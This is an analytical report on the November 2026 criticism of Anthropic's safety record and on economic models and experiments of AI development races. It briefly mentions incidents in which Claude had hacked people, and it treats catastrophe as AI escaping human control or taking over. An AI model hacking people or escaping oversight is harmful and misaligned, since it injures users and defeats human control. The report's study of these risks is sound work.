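On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The statement also says that Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to court investors, staff and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026),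 the organisers add that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage and has lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

About 430 people had signed by the following evening, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026). They included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and several of the best-known campaigners for a halt to AI development. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed too. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said the signatories disagree on almost everything but all see the danger of a company that mistakes its own dominance for the greater good. Some signatories probably think Anthropic is moving too fast, and others probably dislike the regulation it supports.

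The signatories include David Krueger, one of the seven experts on the AI Safety Index panel, and Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute. Their signatures are consistent with Anthropic's first place in the index, because a company can be safer than its rivals and still be unsafe. Nate Soares, another signatory, argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that being safer than the competition is not enough. In his view, anyone who sets out to build superintelligence because others would do it worse has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that force the choice.

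Some critics argue that Anthropic's good reputation makes the race more dangerous. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that people at the company know how dangerous the technology is but are "locked in a race to get there first" (Fortune, 2026). They believe that no rival would act as responsibly. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. If safety-minded people join a developer because they trust it, and their work brings dangerous systems closer, then the hiring channel that Amodei relies on also speeds up the race.

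Anthropic has answered such criticism several times. After Coxon resigned, it said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to show that a developer can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and to get companies to compete on safety.

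Amodei gave a fuller defence in October, in his reply to Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI regulation. Calvin had listed nine actions that seemed at odds with Anthropic's stated concerns, including $500 billion in computing deals and heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei answered that the deals and research spending were ordinary business and predated his call for a slower pace. He defended the changes to the safety policy as necessary flexibility. He accepted that the company could have handled three items better, including a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude had hacked people, and the remark that "you can’t do safety from second place". That remark is hard to reconcile with his own view that the race to the top works to some extent even for a company that is behind.

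Amodei then gave his own list of actions that had cost Anthropic money. It supported California's frontier AI law when regulation was unpopular, delayed its Mythos model and refused to sell to Chinese companies. These costs are decent evidence of sincerity, because a company that cared only about its image would look for cheaper gestures. They don't show that the strategy lowers risk overall, because a company can make real sacrifices and still speed up its rivals more than it makes them safer.

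*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) responds to an earlier essay in which Amodei proposed a slower pace of AI development. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that it comes second to commercial ambition. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and Karpf thinks each of Amodei's proposals would benefit the company and would be open to revision whenever it got in the company's way. He also expects outside evaluators embedded in AI companies to lose their independence unless the government backs them, as it does bank supervisors. The White House has since given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

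Amodei's theory depends on self-interest, so pointing out a company's self-interest does not refute it. He compares the race to the top with Adam Smith's invisible hand, in which people who pursue their own gain end up serving others. A rule that suits Anthropic because Anthropic already follows it could still protect the public. Karpf's objection is strongest where safety and profit conflict, as they do for misuse and loss of control. In those cases, a company has to repeatedly choose safety over its commercial interest, and since November Anthropic has had to answer to public shareholders when it does.

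## How the wish to win erodes safety: models and experiments

A company that puts safety ahead of profit has to decide how much speed to give up, which depends partly on what its rivals do. The worked example at the start of this report gave developers only two choices, careful or fast. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each team choose any level of safety, so we can calculate how far competition lowers it. The model was published in a journal in 2016, and most later work on the subject builds on it or disputes it.

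### A race in which safety costs speed

Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely. The team then picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability equal to the winner's *s*, regardless of the other teams' precautions, and otherwise causes a disaster.

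A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its hostility to the rival. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team with no ill will could still have a high *e* if it expected the rival to misuse a working system.

*µ* determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which outweighs any difference in capability when *µ* is 0.1 but seldom changes the result when *µ* is 10.

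Suppose that there are two teams and that neither knows how capable either of them is. Both choose the same safety level, so each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the cut brings an expected gain of *εse*/*µ*. The cut also costs *ε*/2, because the team had one chance in two of winning anyway and its AI is now slightly more likely to fail. Neither team has a reason to change its choice when the gain equals the cost, which gives

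*s* = *µ*/(2*e*),

or complete safety if the formula comes to more than 1.

With *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, both teams settle at *s* = 0.5 and accept a 50% chance of disaster. Each still wins half the time, as it would if both had chosen complete safety, but its expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If hostility were only 0.5, both teams would choose complete safety.

### More rivals, more hostility and more knowledge

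Teams usually know something about their own capability. In a two-team race, a team that knows its own capability *x* but not its rival's chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risks.

If both capabilities are public, the leader's choice of safety level depends on the gap between them. To overtake a leader with safety level *s* and a lead of *Δ*, the laggard must cut its own safety to just under *s* − *Δ*, which is also its expected payoff from winning. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is its hostility toward the leader. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when these payoffs are equal, so the leader can choose *s* = *Δ*/*e* without being overtaken. With hostility at 0.5, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 60%, and one ahead by 0.1 chooses only 20%.

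Armstrong and colleagues give formulas for the overall chance of disaster in each case. Some values are:

| Teams | *µ* | Hostility *e* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More hostility raises the risk, and a larger *µ* lowers it. Extra teams usually raise it too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to come first when there are more teams. With *µ* = 4 and hostility at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

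Surprisingly, the safest case is the one in which teams don't know how strong they are, because they can't tell whether they need to gamble. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to this state, since they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. That is much less true of today's developers, who can compare their models on public benchmarks every few weeks. For them, the more useful comparison is between the last two columns, which show that learning about rivals can either raise or lower the risk.

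In a newer model, the number of competitors has a more complicated effect. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, give each firm a limited budget to divide between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the risk rises. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected harm from reaching artificial general intelligence outweighs the expected benefit. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, explains that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a disaster caused by another firm, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

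The same critical number determines whether bigger budgets make firms safer. Bigger budgets always bring the technology sooner. They can also reduce the risk when there are few firms, because each can afford more safety work alongside its research, but they increase it in a crowded market. Severely restricting developers' computing power could therefore increase the risk if only two or three developers were left.

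### When a small lead does not settle the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the highest score always wins, so a tiny cut in safety can decide a close race. Real research involves more luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the same basic set-up for two states but lets the lower-scoring one win sometimes. A state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6 and 98% if *m* is 20.

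Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up some safety improves the odds of winning by more. Decisiveness also affects whether it helps to know the rival's strength. Two states that learn they are far apart will compete less, because the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader can relax, while two that learn they are level will both cut corners on safety. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with *µ* at 1.44 and hostility at 0.9, public knowledge is safer than secrecy when *m* is below 6, and secrecy is safer when *m* is higher.

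As *m* grows without limit, their model approaches the earlier one. For the values in this example, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas then give a risk of about 49% whether or not the rival's capability is public. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest when decisiveness is high but not extreme. This is a narrow basis for hiding capabilities, especially since nobody knows the value of *m* for AI.

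Beliefs about decisiveness also matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about fast, certain progress can make states take risks that the technology doesn't justify. They cited the excitement over large language models in 2023, which has proved better founded than they thought.

They also look for these patterns in history. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. The United States had been close behind without hurrying, but it then revived its delayed project and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa secretly built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, without provoking its rivals into a race.

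The atomic bomb is an example of a race becoming more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work. Spending rose sharply, and in 1945 the United States carried out the first nuclear test although some of its physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. The United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which probably explains much of the change. The examples were chosen to illustrate the model, so they are weak evidence that it is right.

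In one extension of the model, the loser's precautions also affect the chance of disaster. This seems particularly relevant to AI companies, which can cause accidents long before anyone has won. Both sides become less careful, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. Safety levels fall by up to 45% when the winner's and the loser's precautions count equally, hostility is 0.9 and neither side knows its own or the other's capabilities.

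### Laggards who can wait, and safety research that backfires

A rival that is behind is sometimes cautious. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model rival states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they have learned to make it safer. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard holds back until it has caught up. A fairly capable laggard that badly wants to win will gamble on the unsafe version.

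In that last case, everyone is safer if the laggard catches up. For example, it might be able to deploy today with a 10% chance of disaster, but get the same performance at a 1% risk if it had its rival's knowledge. While it is behind, it may accept the 10% risk because it expects to lose if it waits. Once it catches up, it has a fair chance of winning without taking that risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a narrow gap is the most dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. The results differ largely because Stafford and his co-authors let knowledge grow during the race and allow states to wait for it. Whether it is wise to help a trailing country or company catch up therefore depends on how bitter the rivalry is and how close the laggard already is.

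In their model, research that makes a technology safer can also increase the danger. Suppose a state chooses a weak version of a system, with a 2% risk of disaster, over a powerful one with a 20% risk. Researchers then cut the powerful version's risk to 10%, which is low enough that the state switches to it, raising the risk it runs from 2% to 10%. Economists call this risk compensation. If the research instead cut the powerful version's risk to 1%, switching would lower the state's risk. When states are already using the most dangerous version, any safety improvement helps.

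### The chance of being found out

The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, and several co-authors have modelled AI races with evolutionary game theory. The developers in these models tend to copy strategies that have worked well for others, rather than calculate an equilibrium, so successful strategies spread. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) sets out the basic version, in which developers meet in pairs and each plays either SAFE or UNSAFE.

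SAFE costs 1 per round, while UNSAFE is free and faster. The two developers divide a market benefit of 4 per round in proportion to their speed. An UNSAFE developer may also be found out, in which case customers reject its product and it earns nothing that round. If UNSAFE is 1.5 times as fast as SAFE, the average earnings per round are:

| Chance of being found out | Own choice | Against a SAFE rival | Against an UNSAFE rival |
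|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | SAFE | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0% | UNSAFE | 2.4 | 2 |
| 50% | SAFE | 1 | 1.8 |
| 50% | UNSAFE | 1.2 | 1.5 |

If an UNSAFE developer is never exposed, UNSAFE earns more than SAFE against any rival. At a 50% chance of exposure, SAFE earns more against an UNSAFE rival, because the SAFE developer gets all the business whenever its rival is exposed. Above about 58%, SAFE earns more whether the rival is SAFE or UNSAFE. Exposure alone can therefore protect safety in this model, without fines, as long as customers care about safety and someone checks for unsafe development.

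These sums leave out the prize for finishing first, which in a short race is worth far more than anything earned along the way. They also leave out the probability *p* that a disaster wipes out an UNSAFE developer's gains. If everyone is UNSAFE, the race ends 1.5 times as fast, so developers earn 1.5(1 − *p*) times as much per round as they would if everyone were SAFE. Safety is therefore better for the group once *p* is above 33%. But a developer equally likely to meet a SAFE or an UNSAFE rival earns more by being UNSAFE until *p* reaches 78%. Between 33% and 78%, UNSAFE spreads even though all the developers would be better off without it, and Cimpeanu and colleagues see a need for rules that enforce safety in this range.

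In a very long race, the prize is too distant to matter, and the problem can reverse. With a 50% chance of being found out and a disaster risk below 33%, developers drift towards SAFE although they would earn more if they were all UNSAFE. Han and his co-authors conclude that regulators should then encourage bolder innovation, but they count only the developers' own earnings. A modest amount of harm to outsiders would overturn their conclusion.

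Cimpeanu and colleagues also varied who competes with whom. Arranging developers on a grid, where each had the same number of rivals, changed almost nothing. UNSAFE play became much rarer in nearly all conditions when a few developers had far more connections than the rest, which suggests that regulators might influence a whole industry through its best-connected members. But the simulations had between 100 and 1,024 developers, so they may fit the thousands of companies that build products on AI better than the few that train the most capable models.

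### An experiment with paid players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of this game for money between June 2024 and July 2025. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. The participants' average age was 28, and 44% were from South Africa.

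Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, and both could see all previous results and who was ahead. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Players earned the points shown in the table above for developers that can't be found out. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

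The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. Participants also received £2 for about 20 minutes, and could earn up to £5 in bonuses from the race and a separate gambling task. A player who won or tied after choosing Unsafe in any round risked a setback that would wipe out their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the participant.

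| Maximum risk | Participants | Expected points each if both always play Safe | Expected points each if both always play Unsafe | Share of Unsafe choices after round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 59 | 61.2 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 59 | 27.2 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 59 | 6.8 | 56% |

People played about as safely at 60% as at 90%, though the researchers had predicted safer play at 90%. The difference was only 0.03 standard deviations. Participants' appetite for risk, measured by which of six gambles they picked beforehand, didn't predict their choices in the race either. The 10% group, which the researchers added after seeing the early results, did play Unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation. At that level of risk, Unsafe was the sensible choice even for the pair as a whole.

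After their main predictions were not supported, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people followed their rival. If the rival had just played Unsafe, a participant's odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high, enough to turn an even chance into 70%. The effect was much weaker in the regression they had planned in advance, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that regression, a rival's Unsafe move raised the odds by about a third for a participant who had just played Safe, and the effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Part of the apparent copying may therefore come from differences between pairs.

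The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is even weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of playing Unsafe by about 34%. This result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it lost significance when the researchers excluded the participant's first move (*p* = 0.113). Among participants who had just played Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with those ahead slightly more likely to play Unsafe again. Falling behind may well make people reckless, but this experiment is only weak evidence that it does.

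Participants who opened with Unsafe also had about a third higher odds of choosing it later, though this link too weakened once the analysis accounted for the state of the race. All the measured factors together explain only a small part of people's choices.

Players often chose Unsafe even at 90%, where a pair that always did so could expect about 14p each from the race, compared with £1.18 each if both always played Safe. The rules gave them a good reason to take some risk. In a nine-round game against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move is enough to win by half a step. It brings the whole prize with a setback risk of only 10%, for an expected 99 points instead of 59. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that always playing Safe is not stable at any of the three risk levels once players can respond to each other. This is because the smallest lead wins the whole prize, which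 is also what makes Armstrong and colleagues' race so dangerous.

At the highest risk level, the stable strategy is to start with Safe and then copy the rival. Against someone who always plays Unsafe, a player using this strategy finishes half a step behind but still collects the points for each round. That player never faces the setback because the model applies it only to winners, whereas real AI accidents can also harm whoever came second.

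The experiment also had no group without a rival, so the results can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition and how much to the extra points that Unsafe earned in every round.

### War games

War games trade experimental control for realism. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about the future of AI, participants play leaders of governments and AI companies. They decide what to research, what to deploy and whom to cooperate with, and facilitators work out the consequences. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew on 43 of these games, held over four years, in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025). They describe races in the games as destabilising. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust.

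The war game lets players negotiate, bluff and change their minds about what they want, which the simple models leave out. It is weaker evidence than an experiment because it relies on what the facilitators observed and has no comparison group that played under different rules. The designers also decide how dangerous the technology is, so a catastrophe in the game doesn't show how likely one is outside it. War games are probably most useful for finding moves and misunderstandings that a theorist would not have thought of.

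### Which assumptions do the work

The most important assumption is that safety slows a developer down. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. If it lowers the score by only *k* units, the same derivation gives *s* = *µ*/(2*ek*) for two teams that don't know any capabilities. With *µ* and *e* both at 1, halving *k* from 1 to 0.5 raises the safety level from 0.5 to 1 and removes the danger completely. Some safety work sets a developer back little or not at all, because customers want reliable products. Other precautions, such as delaying a release for months of testing, set it back a lot. Nobody has published a good measurement of *k* for a frontier developer, so the percentages in these models shouldn't be read as forecasts.

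The size of the prize for coming first matters almost as much. In these models, a lead that rivals can soon copy means a low *e*. With *µ* = 1 and two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's, complete safety is the best choice whenever *e* is 0.5 or less. So people who expect leads to vanish quickly can accept the model and still not worry much about racing, while someone who expects recursive self-improvement to make a lead permanent would put *e* close to 1.

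All the formal models treat a company as a single player with fixed aims. Real companies contain people who want different things, and a safety researcher who resigns publicly can change what the company does. Companies also face courts, regulators and customers, and they compete with the same rivals again with every new AI system. Most of these differences should make companies more careful than the players in a one-off race, but pressure from investors or a chief executive who badly wants to be first could make them less careful.

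The stakes were also lower in the online experiment, where participants could lose only a few pounds and could harm nobody else. An AI executive may have a fortune and a reputation at stake, and most of the people a disaster would hurt have no say in the decision. Higher stakes might make executives more careful than the participants, but executives have also spent years competing with the same few people and may feel more hostility toward them than strangers on Prolific feel toward each other after nine rounds.

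## How much of the speed comes from the contest for first place

Armstrong and colleagues' model shows why rivals cut corners, but it doesn't include time, so it can't show how much longer AI development would take if nobody were trying to be first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the difference. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three developers during a takeoff, the period in which AI systems take over AI research and speed it up. He assumes that racing developers finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, and calculates that under a common rule they would take 69 months with a 5.8% chance.

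### Computing power, capability and danger

The takeoff begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 between those points. At full speed, each developer spends 50% of its computing power on making AI more capable, 5% on safety research, and 45% on serving customers.

Capability grows at a speed of *φ*(*F*) × √(*xK*), where *K* is the developer's total computing power, *x* is the share it spends on capability research, and *φ*(*F*) is how productive that research is at capability *F*. Because of the square root, quadrupling the computing power only doubles the speed. But *K* doubles every six months, and AI systems make research ten times as productive by the end, so progress accelerates. The first half of the capability gain takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

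Lowering *x* from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff only from 18 months to 22, because a developer that cuts its research reaches each later stage with more computing power.

Safety knowledge, *S*, builds up month by month and makes every later stage less dangerous. A year of safety research at the 5% share cuts the danger at each later stage to 36% of what it would have been. The danger per month is

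*λ* = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*)*v*] × e^(−*S*),

where *v* is the speed at which capability is growing. The first term, state hazard, is the danger of having a system of that capability in use at all. The second, step hazard, is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. Adding up *λ* over the takeoff gives the cumulative hazard *H*, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). An *H* of 1.39 gives the 75%. Gan assumes that the two hazards contribute equally at full speed, and that three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the climb, which a racing developer gets through in those last three months.

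Going slower therefore means that developers know more about safety at each stage but are exposed to its hazard for more months. Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, *V*, which is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers *H*. It equals *H*′/*τ*, where *H*′ is the hazard that a little more research adds and *τ* is the number of months it saves. At 50% research, a month of extra knowledge lowers *H* by about 0.108 and a month of extra exposure raises it by about 0.026, so *V* is roughly 0.083. If nobody learned anything from safety research, *V* would be negative and even a common rule would not slow anyone down.

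### Two reasons to hurry

A catastrophe caused by any of the three developers wipes out all of them. A developer that speeds up raises the danger for its two rivals too, but considers only its own third of the loss. Gan calls this the hazard externality.

The other reason developers hurry is to win the contest for first place. Half of the industry's value at the end of the takeoff is a prize for one winner, and arriving early helps a developer win it. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ is 0.075, so a developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55% of the time instead of a third. This is business stealing, and the three developers together gain nothing from it because one of them gets the prize anyway.

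These two forces determine how much safety a developer demands in return for waiting. Under a common rule, the industry accepts another month of delay as long as *V* is at least *r*, the monthly discount rate of 0.0025, which is the cost of getting the money later. A racing developer accepts it only if

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of developers and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three developers, that is 0.0075 + 0.075, or about 0.083. A racing developer therefore turns down any month of delay that doesn't buy 33 times as much safety as the industry as a whole would ask for.

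Gan then removes the forces one at a time. The 37-month takeoff in this table comes from applying the model's formula to the research share; the other numbers are Gan's.

| What drives developers | Cut in *H* needed to accept a month's delay | Research share | Takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 0.083 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 0.0275 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
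| Hazard externality only | 0.0075 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.0025 | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's share depends on the order because the forces multiply each other. A developer that counts a third of the danger acts as though every reason to hurry, including the prize, were three times as strong. The average across the two orders is 65%, which is a fairer summary than 91%.

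Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule then reduces the risk to 3.8%. The contest accounts for 69% of the gap if Gan removes it first and 20% if Gan removes it second, for an average of 44%. On average, then, the hazard externality accounts for slightly more of the gap than the contest does.

A research share of 0.06% still allows some research. Computing power that doubles every six months grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months, so by the end that share is more than all the computing power the developer owned at the start. This continued growth is one of the less believable parts of the calculation. Investors might not keep paying for that many chips if research had nearly stopped, and the takeoff would then last even longer.

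A milder common rule, one that may delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, is easier to imagine. With that limit, the best research share is 7.7% and the risk falls only to 47%.

### What the inputs decide

Most of the main inputs come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026. It describes an 18-month takeoff, three leading companies and a 75% chance of AI takeover at full speed, which would fall to about 40% if the government capped the risk each company could run. The group offers these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe.

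The strength of the contest is even less of a measurement. Gan assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, then chose the *κ* that makes them do so. Discounting and the hazard externality explain only 0.0075 of the 0.083, and the calculation attributes the rest to the contest. Any other motive for haste, such as revenue earned along the way or an executive's belief that the danger is exaggerated, would therefore appear as a desire to be first. Gan acknowledges that the assumed spending level largely fixes the contest's share of the extra safety a racing developer demands. A better test is to keep *κ* and cut the prize from half of the industry's value to a quarter. Developers then spend only 8.4% of their computing power on capability research and the risk is 49%, but removing the contest first still closes 86% of the gap.

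The contest matters less if the danger is lower. When the full-speed risk is 15%, removing the contest before the other factors closes 35% of the gap. Below about 11.8%, discounting and the hazard externality alone are enough to push developers past the 50% research share. Gan notes that the median risk estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%. The researchers weren't asked about a full-speed takeoff, so the comparable risk should be higher. Still, an executive who sincerely put it at 10% would race this hard with no prize for coming first, and removing the prize would not slow them down much.

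The main calibration also fails for takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, because no value of *κ* makes developers settle on 50% research. A shorter takeoff packs the same total danger into fewer months, so each month of exposure is more dangerous and developers have more reason to hurry. For a nine-month takeoff, the extra exposure from a month's delay rises from 0.026 to 0.064, while the benefit of extra knowledge barely changes. If *κ* stays at 0.075, developers put everything they can into research and finish in seven months. Median forecasts for this stretch of progress in the AI Futures Project's own model run from 9 to 18 months, so the calibration fails for much of that range.

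### Good for the developers, or for the public?

The common rule in this model is the single pace that maximizes the three developers' combined earnings, which is how a cartel would choose it. In the baseline, this slower pace more than triples their expected earnings at Gan's discount rate, because they are much more likely to survive to collect them. But the calculation leaves out customers' gains from AI and the harm a catastrophe would do to anyone except the developers, and Gan says the benchmark is not a social optimum.

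Those omissions affect the case for slowing down in opposite ways. In a catastrophe, people outside the industry could lose their lives as well as the benefits of advanced AI, which strengthens the case. But the common rule also makes everyone wait an extra 51 months for what the most capable systems can do, which weakens it. In the meantime, the share of computing power that serves customers would rise from 45% to about 95%, but they would be using weaker systems. The model doesn't include prices or demand, so it can't show whether customers would be better off overall.

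Whether the race is better for the public than the 69-month rule depends partly on how impatient people are. For a rough calculation, suppose that a catastrophe deprives people only of the benefits of advanced AI, and that those benefits lose a fixed fraction of their value with each month of waiting. In the 75% case, the race is better only for people whose loss exceeds about 2.6% a month, and few people are that impatient. In the 25% case, the threshold is only about 0.8% a month, or 10% a year, and a seriously ill patient waiting for a treatment could easily be above it. Such a patient might still prefer a gentler rule to an outright race. The case for calling this race gratuitous is therefore strong at the higher risk, but at the lower risk it depends on gains and losses that Gan left out.

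### More developers

In Gan's baseline, two developers each devote 11% of their computing power to capability research, and the risk is 53%. With three developers, the risk rises to 75%. With four or five, each devotes 95%, the most the model allows, and the risk reaches 81%. Each additional developer gives the others one more rival to take the prize from, and each developer then takes a smaller share of the danger into account.

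This assumes that each newcomer brings its own full supply of computing power, and that adding developers who work at the same pace doesn't increase the total danger. If each newcomer adds its own danger, developers may spend less on research as the field grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that more firms mean more risk, though the firms in their model share a fixed pool of resources.

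Polborn (2025), an earlier paper by one of those co-authors, presents a model with the opposite result. In it, the most reckless player alone determines how much risk everybody takes, and extra players make the group less reckless. The dangerous step is going from one competitor to two. Economists therefore disagree about how another developer affects the risk, and the answer depends on details of the contest that nobody has measured.

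Even if Gan is right that having fewer developers lowers the risk, reducing their number is a weak remedy. Going from three developers to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, while a common rule that leaves all three in business lowers it by 69. Removing a developer would also concentrate control of the technology.

### One careful developer, and a quota for safety

Suppose one developer adopts the common rule's pace by itself. Its two rivals slow down from 50% research to 35%, and the total risk drops to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. By the model's formula, the careful developer's chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1%.

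UChicago Harris is more hopeful about such commitments. In its account of the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, rivals respond to a credible promise of caution by slowing down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each developer keeps whether or not it wins, where *N* is the number of developers. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. The threshold is three times that amount with three developers and eight times with four.

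When a rule applies to every company, no company has to guess how its rivals will respond. Bueno de Mesquita concludes that executives who ask for regulation are not necessarily acting out of public spirit, because a common limit also relieves them of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

Rules about safety spending reduce risk less than rules about speed. If every developer must spend 25% of its computing power on safety research, the racers raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, all that remains, and the risk falls from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on capability research, the risk is 4.1%. When Gan makes safety research more productive, racing developers also speed up, which cancels 26% to 34% of the gain. The White House Accord of September 2026 would not slow the race in this model because it covers safety controls and audits but not speed.

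The AI Futures Project's proposal also includes a 25% safety minimum, but the 53.6% figure does not apply to it. The proposal would reserve another 70% of computing power for outside customers, which leaves only 5% for capability research. In Gan's model, limiting every developer's capability research to 5% lowers the risk to 40%, even if safety research stays at its original share.

### Publishing everything

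In Gan's most surprising result, developers slow to the common rule's pace without the rule if each publishes its capability findings immediately. They then all work from the same knowledge, so none can get ahead and the contest disappears. The hazard externality also disappears, because each developer now faces the same trade-off between time and danger as the whole industry. One developer's extra research brings everyone's arrival forward by a third as much as if all three did the same, and it raises the shared danger by a third as much.

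Instant copying would curb a gratuitous arms race in AI, because a firm that can't keep its discoveries to itself does less research. Economists usually treat instant copying as a problem for the same reason.

Full openness goes much further than releasing an open-weight model, which shows outsiders a finished product and leaves the developer free to work on the next one in secret. Gan points out that any delay in publishing or any research kept private brings back part of the contest, and that foreign rivals could read the findings too. In the model, catastrophe means AI escaping human control. Criminals or terrorists who might use what the developers publish are left out, so the model can't show that full openness would be safer overall.

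### Rivals who watch each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time, and finds that restraint can sometimes last without a government to enforce it. Voluntary restraint looks hopeless in Gan's model because each developer chooses a research share at the start and keeps it, so none can punish a rival for speeding up.

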